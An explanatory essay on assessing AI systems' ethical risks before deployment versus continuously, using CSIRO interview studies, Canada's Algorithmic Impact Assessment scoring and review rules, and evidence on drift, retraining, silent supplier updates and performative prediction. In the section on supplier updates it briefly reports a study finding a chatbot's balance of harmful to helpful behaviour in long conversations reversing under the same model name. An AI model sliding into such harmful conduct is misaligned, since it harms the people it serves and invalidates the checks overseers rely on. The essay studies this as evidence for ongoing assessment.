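# Assessing the ethical risks of AI systems once before deployment or continuously through their life

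## What ethical risk assessment is and why its timing is disputed

An ethical risk assessment of an AI system is a structured, written judgement of how the system might wrong or harm people. Organisations use it to help decide whether and how to use the system, and public bodies often call it an impact assessment. It is often a questionnaire that the project team completes before launch. The best-known public example is Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), a scored questionnaire that federal departments must complete for automated decision systems.

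A questionnaire completed before launch is a point-in-time assessment, meaning that it describes the system on one date. Many AI systems later change because their owners retrain them on newer data or because they keep learning during use. Since 2021, researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, have argued that point-in-time assessment is not enough for such systems and that organisations should assess them continuously. Continuous assessment combines scheduled reviews, ongoing monitoring, and fresh assessments after certain events, but does not require rerunning every test all the time.

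### What makes a risk ethical

Writers on AI ethics often use the term "ethical risk" without defining it. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025), in *Ethical risk for AI*, define it as the possibility that a stakeholder connected to an AI system fails in an ethical responsibility towards another. A stakeholder is anyone who affects the system or is affected by its use. Ethical risk therefore includes the chance that an AI system leads someone to wrong or harm others in ways that no law or performance target covers.

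The definition has to cover wrongs as well as harms because someone can be wronged without being harmed. A reckless driver who hits nobody has wronged the other people on the road, arguably without harming them. Douglas and colleagues therefore object to an earlier definition in a British standard for robots, which equates ethical risk with the probability of "ethical harm", meaning damage to psychological, social or environmental well-being. That definition can miss an action that violates someone's rights without causing measurable damage.

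Ethical risk, the chance that a system will wrong someone, is distinct from legal, reputational and safety risk. For example, a public agency might use a model to sort benefit applications into a fast queue and a slower queue for closer checks, and retrain the model every quarter. The agency's legal risk is its exposure to lawsuits and findings that it broke the law. Its reputational risk is the damage that bad publicity would do to its standing. Safety risk, the chance of injury or damage when the system runs or fails, is small here, though it would be large for a self-driving taxi. If the model sends an honest applicant to the slower queue for six weeks, and the agency gives her no reason and no way to object, the agency has wronged her, even if it acted lawfully, the press never noticed and the model met its accuracy target. The four risks can also occur together, as when a self-driving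 taxi hits a pedestrian.

Douglas and colleagues look for ethical risks by asking who decides about a risk, who benefits from it and who bears it. Passengers in a self-driving taxi chose to get in, but pedestrians and other drivers bear a risk that the developer decided on, and they can do little about it except campaign for a ban. Douglas and colleagues call such a relationship domination when the developer's power has no effective constraint, such as known rules or a duty to answer to the people at risk. Applicants in the invented benefits case are more like the pedestrians than the passengers because they have no other agency to apply to.

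The responsibility-based definition has two consequences for the timing of assessment, although the authors do not draw them out. First, relationships between people can change while the software stays the same. If the invented agency began using the queue rankings to pick people for fraud investigations, it would have new obligations to applicants even though the model had not changed. Second, the definition identifies who owes what to whom but provides no scale, so an assessor cannot use it to determine whether an ethical risk has doubled. By contrast, the EU's AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, which at least suggests how to compare this year's risk with last year's.

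### The life of a system and the ways it can change

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an intergovernmental standard last revised in 2024, divides an AI system's lifecycle into planning and design, collecting and processing data, building or adapting a model, testing, deployment, operation and monitoring, and retirement. These phases often repeat and need not come in order. For example, a team that finds a fault in operation may go back to collecting data. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) uses a similar sequence but lists continuous validation and re-evaluation as separate stages between operation and retirement. Standards bodies therefore commonly include reassessment after launch in their descriptions of AI systems. The dispute is over whether ethical assessment follows the same pattern in practice.

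How much an early assessment goes out of date depends on the kind of system it describes. The OECD notes in its definition of an AI system that systems differ in their "adaptiveness after deployment".

A fixed model keeps the same parameters after training, so what an assessor wrote about the model itself stays true for as long as the organisation uses it. The circumstances of its use can still change. Different people may start applying, the data may drift away from the training data, and ideas about acceptable treatment may shift. The training chapter *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning* lists this last change, which it describes as evolving legal and societal norms, as a reason for re-evaluation.

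A periodically retrained model changes in steps. If the hypothetical benefits model goes live in January, the version the assessors examined is out of service by April, and after two years the agency has replaced it eight times. But each replacement has a date, and somebody presumably approves it, so the agency has an obvious time to check whether the old assessment still holds.

A model that learns automatically during use never reaches a settled version that an assessor could describe. Its behaviour may change within days without a new release. An assessor can still examine the learning process and the limits on it, or sample the system's behaviour at intervals.

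Writers on the subject tend to use "continual learning" for both frequent retraining and automatic learning. The objection to one-off assessment is strongest for systems that learn automatically during use. It is also strong for retrained systems, unless the organisation checks each new version. For fixed models, its strength depends entirely on how much their surroundings change.

### The CSIRO interviews

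The best-known form of the complaint comes from interviews that a CSIRO team conducted between February and April 2021 with 21 of the agency's own scientists and engineers about ethics in their AI work. Ten worked mainly in computer science, six in health and biosecurity, and five on land and water. More than half were team or group leaders. The team recruited them through a call for participation and then through earlier participants' recommendations, and stopped when further interviews no longer seemed to add new perspectives.

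*AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest account of the method. Each participant received a summary of the Australian government's eight voluntary AI ethics principles before the interview. The interviewers asked which three or four mattered most in the participant's work, how each had come up, what the participant had done about it and what tools would have helped. The interviews lasted from 22 to 59 minutes, with a median of 37. Three interviewers from different research backgrounds then sorted the responses under the eight principles and cross-checked one another's analysis.

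Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2021) started the dispute in *Software Engineering for Responsible AI* when they found that teams assessed risk in a "done-once-and-forget" way, at one point in development. They wrote that this falls short for AI systems that keep learning and whose behaviour is highly uncertain.

The evidence printed beside that finding is thin. It is mainly one participant's description of a privacy impact assessment, a lengthy process that led the team to build privacy controls into its system. The quotation doesn't mention whether the team ever returned to the assessment. "Done-once-and-forget" is the researchers' phrase, and the published protocol has no question about how often teams reassess, though the subject may well have come up in conversation. The inference could easily be right, but a reader can't check it against the quotation.

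Other remarks from the same interviews support the complaint better. One participant, thinking of systems that change over time, asked "when do you have a complete assessment really?" Another pointed out that a disease model built on ten-year-old data no longer represents current risks and at least needs recalibrating. A third said that developers don't control whether a system still works in ten years, which suggests that assessments might lapse partly because the people who did them have handed the system over. Lu and colleagues also report a strong desire for monitoring after deployment. One participant wanted to be able to tell a client that it was still compliant but that its values were rising towards the threshold.

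In a later paper on the same interviews, *Towards Implementing Responsible AI*, Sanderson, Lu and colleagues (2022) use softer wording. They write that such assessments "generally follow a do-once-and-forget approach", which takes no account of AI systems that "may continually learn and adapt". This version is more defensible because it allows for exceptions and does not assume that every AI system learns. They also object that the frameworks participants used were not made for AI.

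Interviews like these can show what practitioners notice, what they find difficult and what reasons they give. They can't show what share of organisations assess once and stop, especially when the participants were twenty-one volunteers and people recommended by colleagues, all from one research agency. The team also didn't compare systems assessed once with systems assessed repeatedly, so we don't know whether a second assessment would have caught anything the first one missed. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their participants may not represent AI developers at large, but still believe the study generalises to most AI development teams. That is hard to accept because, by their own account, most participants worked mainly on research projects and concentrated on building models, while an agency that runs a benefits system for years has different staff and duties.

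Human-centred values, which in the Australian principles means respect for human rights, diversity and individual autonomy, came up in 3 of the 21 interviews. Reliability and safety came up in 19, transparency and explainability in 18, and privacy and security in 17. Participants were choosing the principles most relevant to their own work, and some of that work involved little contact with the public, so the low count doesn't show that human-centred values can't be measured. But one participant quoted by Sanderson and colleagues did identify a difficulty: "Values are often implicit." If a team has never written down which values its system should respect, it has nothing to check the system against, before or after launch.

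### From a finding to a recommendation

The CSIRO group repeated the complaint the following year in a research agenda, *Towards a Roadmap on Software Engineering for Responsible AI* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022), which says that ethical risk assessment is "often" done only once and should be "dynamic, adaptive, and extensible". Its example of a one-off assessment is the Five Safes Framework, which comes from data governance and is not specific to AI. The roadmap draws on a review of 159 studies, but the reviewers selected papers that offered concrete solutions, so the review shows which remedies researchers have proposed but is weak evidence of what organisations do.

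Lu and colleagues draw a useful distinction in the roadmap between a system's outputs and its outcomes, meaning whether it behaves responsibly in its setting. They write that existing monitoring mostly tracks outputs, through figures such as accuracy, and neglects outcomes. An organisation could therefore monitor a system every hour without reassessing its ethical risk. The invented agency, for example, might know its model's exact error rate but not whether applicants understand the decisions they receive.

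In *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) collect reusable practices from 205 academic items and 69 from governments, companies and other practitioners. They write that current assessment happens once, looks at algorithms rather than whole systems, and covers only some principles, such as privacy or fairness. They name Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) as an example of assessment at a particular development step. Instead, they propose "extensible, adaptive and dynamic" assessment, which an organisation would repeat through the system's life and adjust to its cultural and other context.

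CSIRO's paper and website classify Canada's AIA differently. The paper uses it as an example of done-once-and-forget assessment. The catalogue's online entry, CSIRO's *Extensible, Adaptive and Dynamic RAI Risk Assessment*, also criticises done-once assessment but lists the AIA among the "known uses" of the continuous approach. Most of that list also appears in the paper under ordinary ethical risk assessment, so the team may have carried it over. Neither text contains evidence about how Canadian departments use the tool after launch, so the label "done once" needs checking against the tool's rules and the published record.

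In the catalogue, Lu and colleagues call continuous assessment desirable but concede that some principles, such as human-centred values, might be hard to measure. They also advise teams to put every ethical requirement into a verifiable form, and to revise or remove any that cannot be verified. A team that followed this advice strictly could end up deleting respect for autonomy from its requirements because it had no test for it. Revising the requirement is the better option, but then someone has to find a test that captures enough of what autonomy means.

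The CSIRO argument contains three claims, and evidence could support one while undermining another. The first is that a single assessment before launch fails for systems that change. Showing that the document no longer matches the system in use is not enough to establish this, because many changes don't affect how anyone is treated. The second is that organisations can reassess ethical risk throughout a system's life, which depends partly on methods and partly on whether anyone acts on the results. The third is that some values cannot easily be measured. If so, this limits what continuous assessment can achieve, since software can monitor only what someone has found a way to count. For a value like dignity, the invented agency would need either a countable proxy or people willing to make the same difficult judgement again every few months.

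## Completing Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

The AIA is part of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which Canada's federal government launched in March 2019. The directive requires departments to complete the questionnaire and then take precautions that increase with the score. The Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers that oversees the public service, issues the directive, and its administrative arm, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, maintains the AIA. The directive also sets out when a department must look at a system again, so whether "done once" is a fair description depends on the directive at least as much as on the questionnaire.

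### Which systems need an assessment

The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any system, tool or statistical model that a department uses to make an administrative decision or a related assessment about a client. Administrative decisions, such as who gets a benefit or who may enter Canada, are those that officials make under legal powers and that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests.

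A department can't avoid the AIA by leaving the final decision to an official. The slides for the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) list systems that only score or classify cases, flag unusual ones or recommend an option, and all of them fall under the directive. Simple technologies not usually considered AI do too. The directive excludes systems in test environments and, according to an earlier text (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, 2021), national security systems. It applies to systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020.

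The assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, a senior civil servant, is responsible for the assessment. In practice, a team fills in an online form. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the official guide to the form, recommends a team that knows the service, the data and the system design. The form isn't onerous. An earlier online version, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, had around 80 questions and an estimated completion time of at least 35 minutes. The current version has 106 questions.

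The department answers the questions about its own system, which gives it some room to rate the system generously. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that a Secretariat official named Deshaies said in 2024 that AIAs had improved since the process began but still varied in quality. Departments don't have to work with his team, though he thought that doing so made an assessment more robust. They must publish the final results on the government's open data portal, so outsiders can at least read the answers.

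### The questions and the score

Of the 106 questions, 65 concern risk and 41 concern mitigation, meaning what the department does to manage the risk. Each scored answer adds points, and each area has a maximum score. The table's last column gives the scores for the invented benefits-triage model.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Invented benefits model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
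| System | 9 | 17 | 6 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 7 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 31 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 30 |
| **All risk areas** | **65** | **169** | **90** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 | 5 |
| De-risking and mitigation measures | 37 | 67 | 57 |
| **All mitigation areas** | **41** | **77** | **62** |

The project questions include whether the work attracts intense public scrutiny and whether it serves disadvantaged groups. The system questions include who built the software and whether the department could carry on without it. In the impact area, the team judges how long the effects of a decision could last, how easily the department could reverse them, and how much they could harm people's rights, health and finances. One impact question covers equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy together. The data questions cover personal information, security classification, where the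 data came from and whether they represent the people the programme serves.

Impact and data together account for 107 of the 169 risk points, or 63%, so the score depends mainly on what a decision does to people and what information it uses. That is sensible for a tool for setting how much caution a project needs, because a model that suspends disability payments should get more oversight than one that suggests library books, even if it works much better.

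Dividing the risk points by 169 gives a percentage, which places the system at one of four impact levels. A score of up to 25% is Level I (little or no impact), up to 50% is Level II (moderate impact), up to 75% is Level III (high impact), and above 75% is Level IV (very high impact).

The invented model scores 90 points, or 53%, which puts it at Level III before any deduction for mitigation. The boundary between Levels II and III is at about 85 points, only five points lower.

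The Government of Canada published an AIA for a real machine-learning model with a similar purpose. It predicts the outcome of recalculating terminated or dormant Employment Insurance claims, so that officers can start with the cases that matter most. The invented model instead handles new applications, from people who don't yet know whether they will receive any money.

### What each level requires

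At every level, a department must consult its lawyers before development, test and monitor outcomes, and tell people how they can challenge a decision. Other duties increase with the level. The table gives the main ones in the directive's 2023 text.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review by qualified experts | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
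| Notice to clients | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation about the system | Same as Level III |
| Human role | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | A human makes the final decision | Same as Level III |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

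For the June 2025 amendments, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed stricter requirements for the lower levels. Clients would receive notice even at Level I, and the assistant deputy minister would have to approve systems at Levels I and II. Humans would also stay involved in quality assurance at those levels and could override the system. At Levels III and IV, anyone refused a benefit would get an explanation of how the system reached its output and how officials used it.

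The expert reviewers could be academics, government specialists, contractors or researchers from non-governmental organisations. The 2023 text also allowed a department to publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead. The Secretariat proposed to drop this option because journal reviewers were unlikely to examine the technical and ethical questions relevant to the directive. It also proposed that the experts review the AIA itself as well as the system. This would matter a good deal because departments score the questionnaire themselves. However, Level I projects would still not be reviewed, and a department that underestimates its project's risks is more likely to rate it Level I.

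For the invented agency, the boundary between Levels II and III matters most. At Level II the agency could let the model act alone, but at Level III an official must make the final decision and the head of the department must approve the system. Expert review would be much the same at either level.

### The 15% deduction

The mitigation points can affect the level only if the department earns at least 80% of the maximum. The tool then deducts 15% from the risk score, and points above the threshold bring no further reduction.

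Since 80% of 77 is 61.6, a department needs 62 points. The invented agency has exactly 62, so the deduction applies:

90 × 0.85 = 76.5 points, and 76.5 ÷ 169 = 45%.

The model drops to Level II. With 61 mitigation points, it would keep all 90 risk points, score 53% and stay at Level III. A single point, for better record-keeping for example, therefore determines whether a human has to make the final decision.

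A threshold is defensible. If every measure lowered the score a little, departments could pick the easiest ones until they reached the level they wanted. The deduction is also too small to make a very dangerous system look harmless. A system with all 169 risk points would still score 85% after the deduction and remain at Level IV. The deduction moves a system from Level III to Level II only if it has roughly 86 to 99 risk points. Most systems will not be near a boundary, so the deduction will not change their level.

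The weakness is that all the mitigation points go into one total, whatever risk they address. A department can use points earned for protecting privacy to offset a risk of unfair treatment. It can even skip consultation, because the other mitigation area is worth 67 points, and a department could lose five of those and still reach 62. This is a serious defect for assessing ethical risk, because the consultation questions record whether the department spoke to the people its system affects most, and good encryption doesn't make up for failing to hear them.

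The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also states that carrying out the measures required at a level does not change that level. Mitigation answers count toward the deduction only while the team is completing the questionnaire. Once the tool has assigned Level III, hiring reviewers and training staff as Level III requires won't lower the project to Level II. Only a new AIA with updated information can do that.

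### How the questionnaire treats learning systems

The most direct question about learning, number 6.6, is whether the algorithm will "continue to learn and evolve as it is used" (Government of Canada, *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, 2025). A team that answers yes must then state whether it has mechanisms to monitor the changes.

Those answers can add little to the total. The whole algorithm area carries at most 15 points, about 9% of the risk score, and it also covers trade secrecy, how hard the algorithm is to explain and whether it uses protected characteristics such as race or disability. Suppose the invented agency switched from quarterly retraining to a model that learned automatically from every application. The system's algorithm score is 7, so the change could add at most eight points. The risk score would then be 98, or 58%, which is still Level III. With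 the deduction it would be 83.3, or 49%, which is still Level II. This is one of the biggest changes an agency could make to how its model behaves over time, but it wouldn't change this system's level unless it also altered the answers in other areas.

It isn't obvious how the agency should answer 6.6. Its model changes four times a year but stays fixed between releases, so it does not learn "as it is used" in the ordinary sense. The team could reasonably answer no and would then skip the follow-up about monitoring the changes.

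Retraining first appears by name in question 12.18, which asks whether the team will be "regularly retraining the model or reviewing the rules". The question is in the mitigation part of the form, where a favourable answer raises the mitigation score. The AIA therefore treats the critics' main reason for distrusting an old assessment as a way of managing risk. Retraining can stop a model from relying on outdated patterns, but it also replaces the version that the assessors examined. The form awards points for the first effect and has no matching risk question about the second. If a yes to 12.18 is worth even one point, the invented agency would have only 61 without it, so its promise to keep changing the model would have moved the system from Level III to Level II.

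The rest of the mitigation section is better suited to systems that change. Whatever they answered at 6.6, all teams must say in question 12.19 whether they have processes to detect changes in performance over time, and then whether they have a process for updating the system in response. Other questions cover whether they keep an up-to-date log of changes to the model and an audit trail that identifies the version behind each decision. These records can help an agency reviewing a complaint after several retrainings find out which version of the model ranked the applicant. But these answers count towards the same 62-point threshold as all the others, so a department can reach it without keeping version records if it earns enough points on other questions.

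A repeated AIA could also reflect some effects of retraining through its data area, which has the highest maximum score of the six risk areas. Two of the questions in this area are whether the training and testing data represent the people the programme serves and whether the training data contain biases that could lead to discrimination. If the invented agency retrained on a quarter in which few people from remote areas had applied, an honest team might have to change its answer to the first question. The impact level could then change for a reason connected with how applicants are treated, but only if somebody answered the question again after the retraining.

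The instructions for unknown answers are harder to defend. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells teams that don't know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but for risk questions it means an unknown danger is scored as if it were absent. Question 6.6 offers only yes and no, so an agency that buys a model and can't find out whether the supplier lets it keep learning would presumably answer no. Some questions, including the two about representative and biased training data, avoid this problem by offering an "unsure" option and a box for the reason.

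This matters most early in a project, when the team knows least about the system. A low score at that stage doesn't by itself show whether the system is fairly safe or the team has yet to learn much about it.

### When the department must assess again

The rules address a department's limited knowledge early in a project partly by requiring it to complete the AIA twice, at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into production. The second time, the department checks that the results describe what the team built. It publishes this version as the final result.

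Many questions change tense between the two rounds. At design, the department reports whether it will consult the people most affected, and before production it reports whether it did. A department can therefore earn mitigation points for a plan in the first round and lose them in the second if it hasn't carried out the plan. If the invented agency had promised a process for documenting data problems and never set it up, its mitigation score could fall from 62 to 61 just before launch. The system would return to Level III, and the agency would have to put an official in charge of final decisions before the system could go live.

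The duty to reassess after launch has become stricter over time. In the 2021 text of the directive, section 6.1.3 required a department to update the AIA when the system's functionality or scope changed, but it set no schedule for updates. A department could have run a model for years on a changing population without having to update the AIA, as long as the system's functionality and scope stayed the same.

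The amendments of 25 April 2023 closed much of that gap by requiring departments to review and update the AIA "on a scheduled basis", as well as after changes in functionality or scope. They also extended the directive's reach and added requirements on bias testing, data governance and explanations, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

The amendments of 24 June 2025 added an approval requirement to section 6.1.3, which now requires departments to review, approve and update their published AIAs. The Secretariat's proposals assigned approval to the responsible assistant deputy minister, which makes it harder for a senior official to claim ignorance of an outdated form. The proposals also required departments to record complaints, unexpected impacts and staff overrides of the system, and to use the findings to correct problems. These records could reveal wrongs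 that an accuracy figure would miss, such as applicants repeatedly failing to get a reason for a delay. The Button Newsletter, which covers Canadian government, gave 24 June 2026 as the compliance deadline for existing systems.

Another proposal for 2025 was less useful for systems that change. Before putting a system into production, departments would send the Secretariat a summary of how their use of it is fair, effective and transparent. The Secretariat would then publish an annual overview of departments' reporting. Because the summaries would be written before launch, the overview could look like continuing oversight without containing much new information about systems already in use.

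The rules include scheduled reviews, monitoring and reassessment after certain changes, which are all parts of continuous assessment. The CSIRO group therefore misdescribed Canada's rules when it used the AIA as an example of assessment at a single development step. Its description was too strong even for the 2021 text, which required updates after some changes. The criticism could still be right about what departments do in practice.

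Under the rules, each department decides how often to review its assessment. The Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews when a system handles high volumes, affects many people, operates in a fast-changing environment or is rated Level III or IV, but it doesn't specify an interval in months for any of these. It also suggests that departments align the reviews with their monitoring and reporting, which is good advice because a reviewer with a year of complaints and outcome data has much more evidence than one who only rereads the form.

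If the invented agency chose to review its AIA every January, three retrained versions would come into use between one review and the next. The other duty, to update the AIA after a change in functionality or scope, might not apply to them. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* calls for a new AIA after "significant modifications", and the agency could argue that a routine retraining is not significant. The 62nd mitigation point also removes one of the Secretariat's reasons for reviewing more often, by lowering the system to Level II.

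Repeated assessments can be hard to compare because the questionnaire also changes. The Secretariat reviews the directive every two years and revises the AIA to match. The AIA had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions before the 2025 update, and now has 65 and 41. A department that assessed an unchanged system in 2024 and again in 2026 could therefore get a different impact level. To learn whether the risk itself had changed, the team would have to compare its answers to each question that appears in both versions.

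## How a finished assessment goes out of date

An assessment describes one version of a system, the data behind it and the way people used it at the time. Any of these can change after the assessors finish. Some changes affect no one, but others put people at risk of wrongs the assessors never considered. Harmful changes may not show up in the figures that agencies usually watch.

### An error rate that stays the same

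Each quarter the invented benefits model sorts 10,000 applications, 9,000 from group A and 1,000 from group B. It should send applications that contain mistakes to a queue for closer checks and the rest to a fast queue. At launch it puts 10% of each group's applications in the wrong queue, so the assessors record that it is equally accurate for both groups.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
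| Applications each quarter | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Errors at launch | 900 (10%) | 100 (10%) | 1,000 (10%) |
| Errors six quarters later | 810 (9%) | 190 (19%) | 1,000 (10%) |

Six quarters later, the overall error rate is still exactly 10%, although group B's has nearly doubled. Group A supplies nine-tenths of the applications, so a fall of one percentage point in its error rate cancels out a rise of nine points in group B's. If both rates changed in equal steps, the agency would count 1,000 errors every quarter, but over the six quarters the model would make 315 more errors about people in group B than at the launch rate.

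*Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* defines fairness drift as performance drift that differs across groups. An overall error rate can also hide a change in the kind of error. Delaying an honest applicant for six weeks and paying a faulty claim too quickly are different wrongs, but each counts as one error.

### Changes in the applicants and in the right answers

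Statisticians write P(X) for the distribution of a model's inputs, such as applicants' incomes and household sizes. This distribution changes if, for example, a factory closes and many people who have never claimed a benefit apply at once. The model treats each application as it would have before, but it was trained on data from few people like these, so it makes more mistakes about them. If most of the new applicants belong to group B, that group's error rate rises.

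P(Y|X) is the probability of each possible right answer Y for given inputs X. It can change while the applications look the same. Suppose a new law lets seasonal workers average their earnings over a year. An application that shows three months of high pay used to need closer checks and now doesn't, but a model trained before the law still sends it to the slower queue. Comparing this year's applications with last year's won't reveal this, so the agency has to find out the right answers, which usually takes longer.

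The share of people with a given outcome can also change within one group. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift (2026)* shows that this affects common measures of fairness differently. Equalised odds requires a model to have the same error rates in each group among people with the same true outcome, while demographic parity requires it to select the same share of each group.

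Suppose that at launch 20% of applications from each group contain mistakes. The model flags 90% of those for closer checks, and wrongly flags 10% of the others. It therefore flags 26% of each group:

(0.20 × 0.90) + (0.80 × 0.10) = 0.26.

The agency then issues a badly translated form, and the share of group B's applications with mistakes rises to 40%. The model now flags 42% of group B:

(0.40 × 0.90) + (0.60 × 0.10) = 0.42.

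The model still flags 26% of group A. Equalised odds still holds, with an error rate of 10% in both groups, but demographic parity now fails even though the model has not changed. An assessment that relied on demographic parity would be out of date. One that relied on equalised odds would still be correct about the model but would miss the agency's mistake with the form. This assumes that faulty and correct applications each have the same features as before. If the new form produced unfamiliar mistakes, the model might detect fewer of them, and equalised odds could fail too.

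The US Veterans Health Administration's Care Assessment Needs score, which is used nationally, estimates a veteran's chance of going into hospital or dying within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) recalculated the scores of more than 5 million veterans a year with the same formula and compared them with what happened. Overall accuracy barely changed between the 2016 and 2020 scores. But among the veterans with the highest 10% of scores, the share who went into hospital or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. Kolla and colleagues estimate that drift over this period added 18,288 false alarms.

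Most of that fall seems to come from the outcome becoming less common. Its rate among all veterans fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, while the cut-off still marked a tenth of them as high risk. At the start, high-risk veterans were about 4.9 times as likely as the average veteran to have the outcome, and at the end they were 4.8 times as likely. The score therefore sorted people almost as well as before, but a doctor who interpreted a high score as they had in 2016 would have been wrong more often.

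### Retraining and replacement by the supplier

Retraining can correct some of these problems but also create new ones. If the invented agency's retraining process minimises total errors, the launch version ranks no higher than the one that makes 190 errors about group B, because each makes 1,000 errors in total.

In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of updating models, using records of 1.7 million operations at US veterans' facilities. They used 2013 records to build models that predicted death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They then applied two versions of each model to cases from the next ten years. They left one version unchanged and updated the other whenever a detector found that its predicted risks no longer matched actual outcomes closely enough. Every quarter, they compared results between Black and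 White patients and between women and men.

In the fixed models, the accuracy gap between women and men grew for all three outcomes. Updating brought it back to near its original size for readmission, reduced its growth for death and had no clear effect for pneumonia. The pneumonia model also became less accurate for both Black and White patients, more so for Black patients. Updating improved accuracy for both groups but left the gap between them.

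A smaller gap isn't always an improvement. In the fixed pneumonia model, the gap between women and men narrowed because predicted risk came to match actual risk less well for men. Updating the model helped men more than women, so in later years the gap was wider in the updated model than in the fixed one. Davis and colleagues think this probably happened because the data included many more men. Women accounted for about 9% of the operations, close to group B's share in the invented example.

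The study tested the researchers' own models on past records, so it doesn't show that any hospital treated patients unfairly. The updates only adjusted the models' predicted risks, whereas the invented agency rebuilds its model each quarter, which could change the results for each group more. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating (2026)* also cites work by Bilionis and colleagues in which retraining on all past data led to a different pattern of fairness than retraining on only the latest batch.

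An agency that retrains its own model knows the date of each new version, but one that buys access to a supplier's model may not. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) use the title term for changes that materially affect how a system behaves towards users but that the supplier doesn't publicly disclose. The supplier might replace the model itself, or change its hidden instructions, its safety filters or the way it routes requests between models.

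Abraham and Bucknall examined the public documents and services of nine companies that sell access to their own language models, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. All nine offered dated or numbered versions. None published enough information for an outsider to confirm that the model answering requests was the one in its safety evaluations. A name can be particularly misleading, as with "deepseek-chat", which DeepSeek has offered since May 2024 while replacing the model behind it several times. The study measured disclosure, so it doesn't show how often suppliers update models without announcing it.

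Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for changes in 189 language-model services from ten providers. Every hour for more than four months, they sent short requests to the services and recorded the probabilities that each model assigned to the first piece of text in its reply. They found 37 likely changes across 29 of the services. The method is very sensitive and can detect new hardware as well as a new model, so many of these changes may have made no difference to users.

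Other tests have found changes that users would notice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models (2026)* reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The paper also cites an early comparison by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who found large differences on several tasks between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They also found that a single version sometimes gave a different answer when asked the same question again, in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases, so a small difference between two tests may be noise.

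Even a dated version of a model may change. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics (2026)* reports an identical experiment run on the same dated version of GPT-4o in May and June 2026. An effect that appeared in all eight runs in May appeared in none of the eight in June. The researchers concluded that an unannounced update was the only plausible explanation, but this is a single case and they couldn't inspect the model.

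The invented agency could face the same problem if it used a supplier's model to summarise applicants' letters before sorting them. Its own change log would not record a change to the supplier's model, even if the new summaries began to leave out details that people in group B often need to explain.

### Models that influence their own training data

A model's predictions can affect the outcomes that it later learns from. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that charges a high interest rate to a customer it considers likely to default. The higher payments then make her more likely to default. They describe repeated retraining under such conditions with this equation:

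$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\; \ell(Z;\theta)$$

Here θₜ stands for the settings of the model now in use, and D(θₜ) is the distribution of cases and outcomes that results from acting on its predictions. The loss ℓ(Z; θ) is the penalty for predicting case Z badly with settings θ. To build the next model, the organisation chooses the settings with the lowest average loss on those cases. Their distribution depends on the model now in use, whereas in ordinary machine-learning theory it is fixed.

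The following simple case is adapted from the coin-flip example in the same paper. Imagine two types of applicant. Without the model's influence, 70% of applications from the first type and 30% from the second would contain mistakes. A high score sends an application to the slower queue, where payslips and addresses go out of date and create more mistakes. A low score has the opposite effect. Suppose the actual rate moves by a fifth of the distance between the prediction and 50%.

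1. The first model learns from old data and predicts 70% and 30%.
2. The agency acts on those predictions, and the actual rates become 74% and 26%.
3. The retrained model predicts 74% and 26%, which moves the actual rates to 74.8% and 25.2%.
4. After more rounds, both the predictions and the actual rates settle at 75% and 25%.

The predicted rates are now exactly right, and further retraining returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues call this performative stability. But the agency's own delays have widened the gap between the two types of applicant from 40 to 50 percentage points. An assessor who checked only whether predictions matched outcomes would find nothing wrong.

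Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles in this way if small changes to the model have small enough effects on the data and the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, it curves up steadily from a single lowest point). Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. It can also settle on a bad model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges on the model with the highest loss once the model's effects on people are counted.

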